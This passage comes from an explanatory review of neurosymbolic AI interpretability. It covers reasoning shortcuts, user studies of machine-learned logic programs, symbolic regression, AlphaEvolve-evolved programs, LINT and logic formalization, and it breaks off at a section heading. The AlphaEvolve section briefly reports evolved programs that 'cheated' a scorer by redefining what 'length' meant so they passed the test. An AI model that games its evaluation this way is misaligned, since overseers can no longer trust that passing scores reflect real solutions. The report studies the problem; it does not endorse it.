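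Stein and colleagues compared the best trained hybrid with the best prompted model on five tasks. The trained hybrids were ahead by 11 percentage points on sums of five digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on identifying leaves. The prompted models were ahead by 39 points on family relationships in CLUTRR and 15 on questions about objects in CLEVR. The prompted models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

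The prompted models also lost less accuracy on slightly noisy images. Adding 3% noise reduced the trained systems' accuracy by 21 points on formulas and 11 on leaves, and the prompted models' accuracy by 6 points on each.

The researchers then looked at questions that the trained system Scallop answered correctly and the prompted model got wrong. Scallop's symbols were correct in none of these cases for CLUTRR, 14% for CLEVR and 16% for leaves. In the CLUTRR example where the program failed when given correct facts, Scallop reached the right answer by producing the false statement that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Some of the trained systems' accuracy advantage therefore came from wrong symbols that compensated for a weak program.

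These percentages describe a selected set of questions, not how often Scallop's symbols are right overall. The leaf result is also uncertain because the people who judged Scallop's descriptions agreed with one another only moderately (0.32 for the leaf's edge and 0.34 for its shape, where 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed with Scallop's description of the edge in 58.8% of cases and of the shape in 60.0%.

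Pretrained models also make mistakes. Marconato and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. If developers use a pretrained model to label concepts for a smaller front end, the front end learns the model's mistakes. Marra and colleagues give the same warning about concept bottleneck models that get their concepts this way. Developers avoid most of the manual labelling, but they still need some human-labelled images to check the concepts.

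### Looking inside the front end

None of the remedies above explains how a network turns pixels into a concept. Marra and colleagues recommend interpretability tools for this, including some that train a more readable model to replace parts of the network. They don't report testing whether such tools can find reasoning shortcuts. The experiments with BEARS and the other remedies evaluated front ends by their outputs.

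A front end that calls pedestrians red lights might still represent the two differently in its earlier layers and merge them only at the end. In principle, the tools could reveal this even though the outputs don't. Developers could then correct the last step without retraining the rest. If the network merged the two early, there would be no separate "pedestrian" feature to recover.

However, to decide that an internal feature represents pedestrians, researchers have to compare it with images labeled for whether they contain a pedestrian. They can also use those images to test the "pedestrian" concept directly. The tools would be most valuable for predicting how the front end behaves in conditions that the images don't cover. The findings might not carry over to a retrained system, because models with similar accuracy can have quite different internal representations, as Marconato and colleagues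 note.

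## Can people understand logic programs that machines learn?

Correct symbols don't help a reader who can't follow the rules that use them. The stop rule fits on one line because a person wrote it. Machine-learned rules can be much longer and can refer to relations that nobody has named. Researchers have tested whether people can use such rules, mostly with programs learned by inductive logic programming.

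### How a machine learns a program

An inductive logic programming system starts with background knowledge and with positive and negative examples of a relation. It searches for a logic program that, together with the background knowledge, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Suppose the background knowledge lists fathers and mothers, including the facts that Jake is Alice's father and Alice is Ted's mother. In the examples, a relation called p holds between Jake and Ted but not between Jake and Alice. With enough examples, the learner could find these rules:

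- p(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if mother(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)
- p(X, Y) if mother(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)

X, Y and Z can be any people. The second rule covers Jake and Ted, with Alice as Z. The four rules together define "grandparent".

The program needs four rules because the background knowledge has no relation for "parent". Some learners can create one, which researchers call predicate invention:

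- p(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
- p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
- p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

The helper relation p1 means "parent", but the learner gives it an arbitrary label, so readers must work out its meaning from the last two rules. Metagol, the learner used in some of the experiments below, builds programs from templates such as "P(x, y) if Q(x, z) and R(z, y)". It replaces P, Q and R with relations it already has or with new ones that it must then define.

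*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) measures a program's size by counting every occurrence of a relation or variable. The next table gives this count for the four programs in the paper's first experiment.

| Relation | Size without the helper | Size with the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |
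| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |

The helper makes the great-grandparent program much shorter, which otherwise needs eight rules, one for each sequence of fathers and mothers. For "grandfather", defining the helper takes more space than it saves.

### Michie's criteria and a test of comprehension

A program in symbolic form may still be useless to the people who read it. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning that distinguish a program's form from its usefulness to people. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who studied only the training data.

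Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. Advocates who call a hybrid understandable because its rules are symbolic have shown that it meets the strong criterion, but they need evidence from people to show that it meets the ultra-strong one.

According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented a test of the ultra-strong criterion before theirs, mainly because the field had no working definition of comprehension. They based their definition on school reading tests, in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility as the mean accuracy with which people who have studied the program briefly can use it to classify new material without seeing the program again. The measure refers to a particular group of people, so a program can be comprehensible to programmers but not to doctors.

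Researchers test the ultra-strong criterion by taking the average accuracy of people who studied the learned program and subtracting the average accuracy of people who studied only the examples it was learned from. Later studies call this difference the explanatory effect. An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

### What names and helper relations do for readers

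In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested 87 cognitive science students in Osnabrück and analysed the results of 78. All had taken at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. They studied a family tree and the programs for the four relations, then answered seven questions about each program, such as whether the relation held between two people.

The target relation was always called p. Some students saw the familiar names "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw q1 and q2, with meaningless strings in place of people's names. Each student received all four programs, two with the helper relation and two without it. The researchers also asked the students to give p a meaningful name, either before or after the seven questions.

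The experiment was easier than the definition requires, because the page with the first question showed the program again. It therefore tested how well people could apply a program more than how well they remembered it.

Students understood the programs better with familiar names. The helper relation made no overall difference. It may have helped with the great-grandparent program when the names were unfamiliar and students had not yet been asked to name the relation, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Asking students to name the relation first didn't improve their answers.

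The table shows mean scores out of 7. The "all students" column combines the paper's averages for those who named p correctly, named it incorrectly or gave no name.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score | Mean score with an incorrect name | Mean score, all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
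| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

Students who named a relation correctly scored higher on all four programs. Finding the name may have helped them answer the questions, but Muggleton and colleagues note that answering well may instead have helped them find the name. Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandfather" for "grandparent", or too broad, such as "related" for "ancestor".

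Program length was a poor guide to difficulty here. The great-grandparent program is the longest when written without the helper, yet it had the highest average score. Every student saw it third, so practice may have helped. The ancestor program had the lowest score although it came last. It is recursive, meaning that its definition of "ancestor" refers to "ancestor" itself, so a reader has to apply the same rule repeatedly to follow a long line of descent.

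Familiar names probably help because readers can use what they already know about families instead of looking up each relation. But a name is no evidence of what a symbol stands for, so a wrong name would mislead readers who relied on it. All the familiar names in the experiment were accurate, so it didn't test this.

### A relation people could apply but not discover

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in made-up chemistry, in which students had to determine when a reaction was "exothermic". The facts had the same structure as the family tree but unfamiliar labels. Metagol learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples.

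Of the 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rule from the same examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one got it right. The researchers excluded that student from the scores, which are again out of 7.

| Group | Score after studying only the examples | Score after seeing Metagol's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules from the start (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

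The first group took two tests, so some of its improvement could have come from practice. But the second group scored 4.33 on its first test, compared with the first group's 1.76, and practice can't explain that difference. The two groups' scores after they saw the rules did not differ significantly.

Muggleton and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The students could apply a relation that almost none of them could discover. But the relation was hard to discover partly because it was not labelled as the grandparent relation, which most people already know. The students also had a good background in Prolog and logic, so the result may not extend to people who have never read a logic program.

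### When correct explanations make people worse

A learned program can also lower people's performance, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found with a board game. Their system, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Its strategy uses "pairs", where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In words, the learned rules are:

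- **To win in one move**, make a move that completes a line.
- **To win in two moves**, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **To win in three moves**, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the school pupils had trouble taking in so much information. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by occupying all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. The Island Game has the same moves and wins as noughts and crosses, but people are less likely to recognise it.

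Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on others, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. Training showed everyone which moves were right. One group also received text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why a move was right or wrong. The main analysis covered 58 people from a crowdsourcing site, 29 in each group, who had initial scores close to average.

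| Winning position | Result for the group with explanations |
|---|---|
| One move from winning | No better than the group without explanations |
| Two moves from winning | Better than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves from winning | Worse than before the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The three-move explanation was accurate, since it came from a correct strategy, but it was still harmful to people. A student sample gave no clear result, but the researchers could analyse only nine students, two of whom received no explanations.

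#### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns how hard a program is to learn. They treat a person who is learning rules as searching through possible programs, and calculate the number of possibilities as

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of available relations, j the maximum number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of rules. MIPlain had four templates and at most two conditions in each rule, and the researchers count two relations. Each additional rule therefore multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven, the size of the three-move strategy, give about 34 billion.

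The researchers estimated people's limits from written descriptions of their strategies. Few descriptions from the crowdsourced group covered more than two rules of the three-move strategy, and few from the students covered more than four. On this account, people learned part of the three-move strategy and made mistakes when they relied on that partial knowledge.

The window's other limit concerns how hard the program is to apply. The researchers estimate this by counting the symbols a person would have to keep track of while working through the rules. An explanation shouldn't help unless following the rules is easier than solving the problem with only basic knowledge of the game. For positions one move from winning, the rule is to find a winning move, which people would do anyway. For positions two moves from winning, counting pairs saves them from working through the opponent's replies.

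These results fit the window but are weak evidence for it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules in the same experiment they used to test the theory. They also count the lack of a benefit in one-move positions as confirmation, although a small study can easily miss a real effect. A better test would be to use the window to predict which explanations will harm a new group of people, and then try those explanations.

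### Teaching the parts first

If long programs are too much for people to learn at once, teaching the programs in parts might help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, which orders a list by repeatedly merging shorter ordered lists. Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Half learned to merge two ordered rows before they learned to sort a jumbled one, and half learned to sort first. Some participants in each half also received explanations of merging based on rules that a version of Metagol had learned.

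In the study's theory, merging is a helper relation that people learn in advance. A learner that already has a program for merging needs three rules for its sorting program, which draw on eight relations, while a learner without one needs five rules that draw on six relations. Ai and colleagues compare the logarithms of 8³ = 512 and 6⁵ = 7,776. By this measure, the learner has far fewer possibilities to search if it learns merging first.

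Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. Participants who learned merging first sorted significantly better in the final test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, whichever task people learned first. Ai and colleagues suggest that merging was already easy enough without explanations.

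Recency could also explain the order effect. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had practised sorting just before the test, while the others had practised merging between learning to sort and taking the test. The researchers acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out.

The researchers also compared participants' sequences of weighings with standard sorting methods. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and received explanations, 7 used something like quicksort, an efficient method, in training, and 13 did in the test. This suggests that explanations can change how people approach a problem without changing their average score. However, the researchers checked several methods in each group and reported the clearest changes, so the finding needs to be tested in a separate study.

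### Rule structure and irrelevant detail

The arrangement of a program's rules also affects how well people understand them, even when the rules do similar things. Muggleton and colleagues review several studies of this. In a 2016 study, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision lists with decision sets. A decision list has the form "if A, then stop; otherwise, if B, then go; otherwise...", so someone reading the fifth rule must also check that the first four don't apply. In a decision set, readers can consider each rule separately. People who read decision sets answered questions about the model faster and more accurately. When asked to describe a class in their own words, they wrote shorter descriptions that were three times as accurate.

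Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested several formats, including decision trees, rules and tables. People using tables were the most accurate, the fastest and the most confident. Developers who want people to apply a learned program may therefore get better results by presenting it as a table than as the list of rules the learner produced.

Leaving out details can also help people understand a program. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) illustrates this with a program that classifies flowers. In the program, a flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, it needs water, and its head is larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud. If all the flowers being considered have spiky leaves, an explanation can omit the spikes (removal). It can also combine "water" and "mud" into "water or mud" (clustering).

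In the experiment, participants saw two flowers, mushrooms or cacti with an explanation of why each belonged to a class, then classified six new ones without explanations. Different groups received either the full explanation or a version with removal, clustering or both. Clustering significantly improved accuracy, and removal significantly reduced the time people took to answer.

The shortened program must classify every case the developers considered in the same way as the original, but it can differ on others. For example, the shortened program concludes that a flower has a scent if it has no spikes, needs water and has a large head, but the original doesn't. The researchers avoided this problem in the experiment because they had checked the simplifications against all the cases they used. A deployed system would need a way to restore the omitted condition when an unusual case appears.

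### Good ratings are not the same as good performance

Hand-written explanations require an expert for each new subject, so researchers have tried to automate them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to explain learned programs for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The best first test splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits.

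An inductive logic programming system learned this strategy. Two language models that specialise in code described the programs in English, and another model summarised the descriptions. Three models rated the results for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. They rated these explanations higher than the fixed templates from the earlier studies of games and sorting. The researchers made the final selection themselves, because some highly rated explanations for one task made the critical mistake of ignoring the circuit's structure.

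They recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Forty learned without explanations, 62 received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short ones written by experts. All then chose tests for circuits, for a similar problem with blocked water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. In the analyses planned before the experiment, neither kind of explanation made a significant difference in any of the three tasks.

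The researchers also looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. Among them, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given no explanations (p = 0.046) or the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The language models' explanations were no better than none. The researchers chose this comparison after the main result, so it justifies another experiment but isn't firm evidence that expert explanations work. The study used models from early 2025, and newer ones might write better explanations, but the problem with the ratings could remain if the judges keep rewarding detail that readers can't use.

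Asking people for their opinion has a similar weakness. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2011 survey in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked participants to rank models by how understandable they seemed. Participants ranked decision trees above rules, but the ranking doesn't show whether they could use either correctly. Ai and colleagues add that people's knowledge of the subject may bias their answers. For example, someone who already understands circuits may approve of an explanation that wouldn't teach a beginner anything.

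Opinion surveys can still show that people dislike a format so much that they won't read it, which a test with paid participants might miss. But in the Island Game, the researchers needed scores from before and after the three-move explanation to show that it made players' choices worse. Asking players whether the explanation made sense could not have shown this.

### The symbols in these experiments were already correct

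All these tests gave people reliable facts or descriptions. They did not have to question whether Jake was Alice's father, whether a marked territory on an island was occupied, or whether a cactus had thick stems. In a hybrid system, a neural front end supplies such facts and can get them wrong.

A high comprehension score for a hybrid's rules would therefore not show that people can predict what the system will do. People who understood the ambulance's rule perfectly would expect it to stop for a pedestrian in an emergency, but would be wrong if its front end classified every pedestrian as a red light.

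Developers could test people twice, first with the concepts that the front end produced and then with only the original images. The difference between the two scores would show how much people's ability to predict the system depends on seeing the symbols. It would also include cases where people misread an image that the front end read correctly, so developers would need correct concept labels to separate people's errors from the front end's.

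## Are machine-discovered programs and formulas readable?

The programs in those experiments had only a few rules, and the researchers already knew what each program should compute. Other systems search for formulas and programs that nobody has written before. These are entirely symbolic, and their inputs are usually measurements or mathematical objects rather than a neural network's predictions, so grounding is less of a problem. But people still have to work out what the formula or program does and why it works.

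### Formulas that fit the data

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary regression starts with a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers. Symbolic regression also tries different forms, built from variables, constants and operations such as addition and logarithms. The idea goes back to BACON, a series of programs from the 1980s. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), BACON could rediscover the forms of well-known scientific laws by looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Under Kepler's third law, for example, the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet.

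Many current methods imitate evolution. They make small changes to a set of formulas, combine parts of the good ones and discard the worst. A long enough formula can fit almost any data, so the search must balance error against length, usually measured as the number of variables, constants and operations. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains that PySR, a widely used program, favours formulas that greatly reduce the error for a small increase in complexity.

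Kepler's law shows why low error isn't enough. The law is T = a^1.5, where a is a planet's distance from the Sun relative to the Earth's and T is its period in years. It has three symbols on the right-hand side. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) gave symbolic regression methods data on six planets. Among the best results, the one closest to the law in accuracy and length had ten symbols, including tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. Its R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was 1.00. With constants refitted for the units above, a formula of the same form is T = 18.96 + 21.72 tanh(0.2a − 1.38).

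| Planet | Distance | Actual period | Kepler's law | tanh formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.87 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 29.45 | 29.46 |
| Uranus | 19.19 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 40.4 |
| Neptune | 30.07 | 164.8 | 164.9 | 40.7 |

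Kepler knew only the first six planets, and the two formulas are almost equally accurate on those. The tanh formula fails badly on Uranus and Neptune because tanh never exceeds 1, so the formula can't give a period above 40.68 years, however far away the planet is. The formula is readable enough that anyone who knows how tanh behaves can see this limit without data on distant planets.

Kepler's law is much shorter than the tanh formula, but the search didn't find it. One likely reason is that Aldeia and colleagues rescaled every dataset before the search. On rescaled data, the law needs extra constants to undo the rescaling and grows to nine symbols, barely shorter than the tanh formula. A formula's length therefore depends on the units as well as on the law. The test was also weak because it used only a quarter of the six planets, which is one or two.

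*ERBench* (2026) argues that researchers should judge discovered formulas on cases outside the range of the training data, such as Uranus and Neptune here. It also warns that the available data may not be enough to tell competing formulas apart.

### How often do the methods find the real law?

The Kepler data belong to SRBench, a benchmark that *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) introduced with 14 symbolic regression methods. Aldeia and colleagues expanded it to 25 methods and ran each 30 times on 24 datasets. No method was best on all of the 12 datasets with no known formula, and the most accurate formula was not always the most convenient. On one of these datasets, FFX was the most accurate method, but Rils-Rols came close with a smaller formula.

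The other 12 datasets come from physics and astronomy, and most have an accepted law. Only one method, ITEA, recovered one of these laws. It found Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period. Its formula, −0.94 log P, has three symbols and an R² of 0.97. For the other laws, the methods usually found formulas that were either longer and more accurate than the accepted law or shorter and less accurate. The closest result to Planck's law, which describes the light that hot objects emit, had 24 symbols and an R² of 1.00, but it used a logarithm and a square root instead of an exponential.

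Higher accuracy can even be a bad sign. Edwin Hubble's measurements of galaxies are noisy, so the correct law doesn't fit them perfectly. Aldeia and colleagues point out that a more complex formula that fits better is often fitting the noise.

Newer methods have the same problem. On biology problems with known equations, the method in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) had a normalized error below one ten-millionth, but its average score for recovering the correct formula was only 0.167 out of 1. Some of the mismatches may be less serious than they look, because software often fails to recognise that two formulas are algebraically the same, as *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) notes. But it adds that many non-equivalent formulas can fit the same data equally well.

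Scientists often read each term of a formula as a separate effect, but two terms can be nearly identical over the range of the data. For example, if a formula contains x + sin x and x ranges only from 0 to 0.2, the two terms differ by less than 0.002. Replacing them with 2x would fit just as well, so the data would not be evidence of two separate effects. *Not Every Term Adds New Structure* (2026) introduces a measure of how distinct each term is from the others. In reference equations from science, 92.6% of terms passed its threshold, compared with an average of 38.3% in formulas from 15 symbolic regression methods.

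These studies compare formulas with equations that scientists already accept. They don't include scientists' accounts of whether they learned anything from a new formula. Mathematicians who work with discovered programs have reported more about this.

### Programs that language models evolve

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for programs instead of formulas. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. A language model then rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next round. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the language model as a "mutation operator" whose changes reflect some knowledge of the problem.

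Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to search for a program that builds a mathematical object rather than for the object itself. Many elegant objects can be described in short code, unlike countless messy ones, so searching for programs favours simplicity and structure. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines.

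FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. When FunSearch's developers read a program for a closely related problem, they noticed that its solution stayed the same if certain groups of three coordinates were rotated. This symmetry is much harder to notice in a list of the solution's points. The developers then restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry and found better ones in higher dimensions.

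AlphaEvolve's programs are often less readable. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in "search mode". Here it evolves programs that look for a good object within a time limit, each starting from the best object so far. The final result may come from a chain of specialised programs, such as one for large improvements and another for fine adjustments. Georgiev and colleagues say that people can't easily interpret these programs, though they can still study the final object. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for problems of every size. This is harder, but it produced some of the results that mathematicians could learn from.

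Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026) observed how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Programs could run to more than 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians rarely judged them by reading the code. Instead, they looked at changes in the score, the objects the programs built, and pictures of those objects. They also used summaries by a language model, which were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely.

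One participant in Bäuerle and colleagues' study of AlphaEvolve couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Some let experiments run longer in the hope that simpler solutions would appear. Others found that a program with an excellent score was cheating. In one case, the program defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant. Like a reasoning shortcut, this passed the formal test for the wrong reason, but the trick was visible in the code. Bäuerle and colleagues work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, and they studied how people worked with it, not how well people understood the programs.

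### Proof without understanding

A program can run correctly without anyone knowing why it works, and a computer can even prove that a result is correct without anyone understanding it. One of AlphaEvolve's results illustrates the difference between working correctly, being proven correct, and being understood.

In a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and each coordinate wraps around to 0 after p − 1, a Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. Mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5, this is at most 53 of the 125 points.

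Running the program for several primes shows only that it works for those primes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave constructions like this to Deep Think, a Google system that writes mathematical arguments in ordinary language. In one case they then used another system, AlphaProof, to turn the argument into a proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step against fixed logical rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, even if no one has followed the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant.

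The four-dimensional result gave mathematicians more insight but has no machine-checked proof. Deep Think's argument revealed a connection to elliptic curves, which number theorists have long studied. This explained why part of the size estimate grows in proportion to p^1.5. The argument was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers checked it by hand. They also found that the construction was nearly the same as a known one.

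Machine-written proofs can make such gaps more common, because checking a proof no longer requires anyone to read it. Bäuerle and colleagues warn that automated systems often produce constructions that give little insight into why a result holds. This may not matter to a mathematician who only needs to know whether a statement is true, but it matters to someone who wants to apply the same idea to another problem.

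### Can a language model measure readability?

Researchers also use program search to produce control policies, which choose an agent's next action, and often claim that these programs are interpretable. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, found that nobody had tested this claim systematically, probably because testing it would require people who understand both programming and the task. They proposed a cheaper test, LINT.

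In LINT, one language model writes a plain-English explanation of a program, without programming terms or a line-by-line description. Another model checks that the explanation follows these rules. A third model receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. It gets five attempts, and the score is how closely the best one matches the original program's behavior.

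Bashir and colleagues first tried LINT, using GPT-4, on ten small C programming tasks, such as computing factorials. Each task had a clear program and an obscure one that had won a contest for unreadable code. All the clear programs scored 1 and all the obscure ones scored 0, although both kinds run correctly.

They then tested programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. To make the programs harder to read, they added lines of code that had no effect. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original.

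| Programs | Original | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a machine | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The scores fell as the researchers expected. A machine-written program picked at random from the same collection matched the original 73% of the time, so with the largest amount of useless code added, the explanation was no better than a random choice by this measure. Human-written programs scored higher, but they were in Java, which GPT-4 probably knew far better than the special game language of the others, so the difference doesn't show that people write more readable code.

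A more basic weakness of LINT is that its score may reflect how familiar the task is, since a language model can write a factorial program from memory if the explanation reveals that the program computes factorials. Matching behaviour can also hide a difference in the rules. In one example, the rebuilt policy no longer gave training workers the highest priority, yet it behaved like the original because the player couldn't afford anything else early in the game. Bashir and colleagues tested no human readers and still regard user studies as the best evidence. They also warn that a language model may know more about a game than the beginners who are supposed to learn from the program. People who read learned logic programs sometimes played worse afterwards, even though the explanations were accurate, and LINT could not have predicted this.

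### Systems that name their own routines

A long program is easier to read if it consists of named routines, but search methods usually give their routines only numbers. The LILO system (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also gives them descriptive names. LILO first solves a set of programming tasks. Then a method called Stitch finds pieces of code that occur in many solutions and turns each into a routine with a label such as "fn_42". Finally, a language model uses examples of each routine in the solutions to write a name and a short description. In a text-editing task, fn_42 was "a or e or i or o or u", and the language model named it "vowel_regex".

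The names also help the language model, because it uses the library to solve further tasks. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs, without the conventional search that the full system also uses.

| Library | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Numbered routines | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Named and described routines | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |

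The language model did worse when given routines identified only by number, and naming the routines recovered part of the loss on two of the three kinds of task. With conventional search added, the full system did better than the language model with no library, solving 77.1%, 96.8% and 49.0% of the tasks of each kind. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

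Grand and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on drawing to mistakes in the names and descriptions. The language model gave two polygon-drawing routines names that described their loops of moving and turning, but not the polygons. It also described one of them as doubling the length of a side, which actually stays the same. The model documents routines one after another, so a phrase that is right for one routine can carry over to another where it is wrong. Grand and colleagues give examples of these mistakes but don't report how often they happen. Newer language models may make fewer of them.

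These names can be as misleading as the ones McDermott complained about, but they are easier to check. A reader who doubts that "vowel_regex" means a vowel can look at its definition and see that it lists the five vowels.

### What people can do with the result later

People can work on a discovered program even when nobody understands it at first. Georgiev and colleagues describe a case involving Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The researchers replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces, added ideas from probability, and obtained a construction that improved on the best one known. Terence Tao, a co-author, developed the result in a separate paper. AlphaEvolve's construction was explicit enough for people to see which part to replace, even though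 it was complicated.

People can also test a neural network and remove parts of it to see what changes, but they can rarely look at a matrix of weights, recognise one part as needlessly complicated and write a simpler replacement. With the tanh formula, a scientist can replace tanh, which flattens out, with a function that keeps growing, and know in advance how this will change the formula's results for distant planets.

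Symbolic form alone doesn't provide this advantage. Bashir and colleagues point out that a neural network is itself a program, in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes. They also doubt that deep decision trees with many inputs are readable, although researchers often assume they are. The Nikodym case needed expert mathematicians, and few users of a discovered program will have that much skill or time.

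Developers can make results easier to study later by asking for readable ones from the start. Georgiev and colleagues wanted programs that people could interpret and that worked for problems of many sizes, so they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small cases. Giving it less data seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

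## What is lost when a language model translates words into logic?

A mathematician can often check what a Lean proof establishes by reading one formal statement. There is more to check in hybrids that answer questions in ordinary language, because a language model writes every formula, including the premises. Researchers call this translation into logic "formalization."

*Logic-LM* (2023) describes the usual pipeline. A language model translates the problem and the question into formulas in a symbolic language. A solver, a program that applies fixed logical algorithms, derives the answer from these formulas. A language model or a set of rules then puts the answer back into words. *CPUNeSy* (2026) credits Logic-LM and two other systems, LINC and SatLM, with establishing this approach. Developers can offer the solver's proof as the explanation, and the proof accurately describes the solver's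 steps.

### A valid proof that Ana may enter

Suppose a building has the rule "Only people with a badge may enter", and Ana has a badge. The rule means that whoever may enter has a badge:

for every x, if mayEnter(x), then hasBadge(x)

This doesn't settle whether Ana may enter, since she might also need an appointment. But a language model could translate the rule the wrong way round:

for every x, if hasBadge(x), then mayEnter(x)

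The solver can now validly prove that Ana may enter, because she has a badge and everyone with a badge may enter. The reversed formula also gives the wrong result for Ben, who has no badge.

| Question | Correct formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| May Ana enter? | can't be determined | yes |
| May Ben enter? | no | can't be determined |

The solver's proof guarantees that if the formulas are true, the conclusion is true. It doesn't guarantee that the formulas mean the same as the original sentences, or that they include everything a reader would take for granted. *Logic-LM* claims that its reasoning is faithful only if the formulation is correct.

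### Errors that the solver reports, and errors that it doesn't

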